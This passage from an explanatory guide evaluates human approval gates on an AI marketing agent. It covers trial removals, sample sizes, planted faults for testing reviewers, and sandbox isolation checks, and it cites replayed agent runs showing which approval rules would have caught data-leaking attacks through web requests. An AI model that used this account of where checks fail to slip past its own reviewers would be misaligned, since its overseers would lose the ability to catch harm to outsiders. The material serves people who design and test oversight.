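In a trial removal, a random share of low-stakes items skips the gate, and someone compares the harm in the two groups. If authors learn only afterwards which items skipped review, they take the same care with all of them, so the trial measures what the reviewer catches. If they know beforehand, it also measures how much expecting a review makes them more careful. The comparison has to include harm to outsiders, for example through a short question to a sample of recipients, or the results will be biased towards removal because nobody looked for that harm.

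For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

items, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares with a problem in the two groups. If 20% of internal drafts need repair without the manager's approval and 10% with it, about 200 drafts per group are enough. If the shares are 4% and 2%, it takes about 1,140.

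This method doesn't work for rare, severe harm. Suppose a gate halves the risk of a data leak from 1 in 10,000 actions to 1 in 20,000. The trial would need about 470,000 actions in each group, and the group without the gate would have about 47 leaks, roughly 23 more than the group with it. Stopping early because no leak has occurred doesn't help, since either group would probably go 1,000 actions without one. The trial would also put people's data at risk without their consent.

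After these steps, the owner can weigh the harm the gate prevents against all its drawbacks, including the time the reviewer spends, the false stops, and any harm to outsiders from the delay.

### "It might prevent a disaster"

A gate with no recorded catches may still guard against a rare but severe harm. Suppose 1 command in a million would leak every client's bank details and do \$5 million of damage, and the reviewer would catch half of these commands. The gate then prevents an average of \$2.50 of harm per command, five times the 50 cents each review costs. At 60 commands a day, the reviewer would probably go decades without catching one.

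But someone could use the same argument to defend any gate, even one for approving font changes. To make it convincing, the gate's defender has to describe the disaster, including which command, using what access, would expose whose data. The reviewer then has to be tested on 40 planted versions of that command. If she misses them all, a common rule of thumb puts her catch rate at no more than about 7.5% (3 in 40). The gate would then prevent at most about 38 cents of harm per command, less than it costs.

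If a gate fails the test, the leak is still just as likely, and the clients have little protection against it at this point. They need a better check, which is often easy to find once someone has named the disaster. One example is taking away the agent's access to the bank details.

The objection is stronger for disasters that nobody has thought of, because a person may notice something odd that no rule anticipated. The owner can partly test this claim by having an outsider invent the faults and telling the reviewer nothing about them. Jarmak would always require human approval for irreversible actions that could do wide damage, because even an agent's clean record could not realistically be long enough to justify dropping it. That is a good reason to have a check there, but it doesn't show that the existing one works.

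### Choosing what to do

Whether a gate protects anyone is a separate question from whether a check is needed at that point in the workflow. If a reviewer approves every mailing without reading it, her gate only causes delay, but the strangers on the mailing list still need a check that works.

| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Keep the gate | It prevents harm to outsiders that nothing else would prevent, and this is worth its full cost |
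| Move it earlier | The reviewer sees the item only after harm has begun, or after so much work that refusing is difficult |
| Review the plan or campaign as a whole | Many requests raise the same question, or the harm depends on how many there are |
| Review a sample | Each fault does little harm or is easy to repair, and the main aim is to notice when the agent changes |
| Replace it with an automatic check | A rule or classifier catches at least as many of the planted faults, with few false stops |
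| Replace it with an undo period | Someone would notice a fault in time and could fully reverse it before it reached an outsider |
| Remove it | Nobody outside can get hurt at this point, or other checks already stop the harm and the gate protects in no other way |

An undo period helps only to the extent that the change can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring things exactly: someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the person responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Restoring even a perfect copy can do harm, because in their tests, restoring a file from a saved copy also erased edits that someone else had made since.

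Automatic checks require human review too. Jarmak points out that even a 1% false-alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. Someone also has to review a sample of the actions that the check let through, including the kinds it is likely to miss, because reviewing only flagged actions won't reveal what it missed.

### Four gates in one workflow

Suppose the bookkeeping company has grown, and its marketing agent now stops at four points. A person approves every command the agent runs in an isolated test environment, a manager approves every internal draft, and someone approves the agent's first contact with strangers. Each new web page also waits a day before publication.

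If the environment is really isolated, the prompts for commands only cause delay. It must hold no customer data or working passwords and have no connection to the internet or the live system. The worst a command could then do is destroy a copy that the company can recreate, so the company should remove the prompts. It should keep them if the agent can reach anything outside. Hsu and colleagues note that even the teams that deploy agents don't always fully measure what the agents can reach, so before removing the prompts, someone should have the agent try to contact a harmless outside address and open a dummy customer record on the live system.

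The company still needs a check where work leaves the test environment, but this needn't add many prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs under different approval rules. A simple rule required approval before actions that change something. A stricter one also required it before actions that could send data out after the agent had read some. In 1,209 harmless runs, the simple rule produced 1,895 prompts and the stricter one 1,904. In the 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, the stricter rule produced a prompt before that action every time, and the simple one did so in only 18. The difference came entirely from treating web requests as a possible way to leak data, and the replay couldn't show whether a person would have refused.

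The manager's approval of internal drafts probably only causes delay as well. Only people working on the campaign read these drafts, and a later check covers anything meant for outsiders. The company could let a random half of the drafts skip the manager for a few weeks, and then review only a sample if the finished work is no worse. Planting a false claim in a draft could reverse this verdict. Suppose the planted claim describes hands-on tests of rival programs that nobody carried out. If the manager catches it because she knows what her team tested, and the later reviewers miss it, her approval protects readers. The company should then keep it for drafts that make factual claims, or have her check those claims in the final version.

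Approval before first contact with strangers is a protective check if the reviewer does the job properly, because no later step can protect the recipients. The company should keep this gate, move it to before the agent collects any addresses, and review each campaign as a whole. The reviewer should not be the person with the sales target, and she needs to see who will receive the emails, how many there are, and why these people might want them.

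Two kinds of evidence would change this verdict. If the reviewer approves test campaigns planted to target people who have asked the company not to write, the gate isn't protecting them, and the company should change the reviewer or what she sees. It should also block those addresses automatically, since a rule can identify them exactly. If all the recipients had asked to hear from the company, they would not be strangers, and approval might only add delay.

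The one-day hold before publication, as currently run, probably only causes delay, because the page sits in a folder that nobody opens and no new information can arrive about it. Records of past holds could change that classification if they show that people corrected or withdrew pages because of something they learned during the day. Even if 50 holds included no such case, the hold could still help about 1 page in 17.

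The company could instead use the one-day hold to check pages that compare rival programs. It could send each draft to whoever ran the tests and ask them to confirm every result before the hold ends. Routine pages could go out at once. So could an urgent correction to a page that is misleading readers, as long as the person who skips the hold records their name and the reason.
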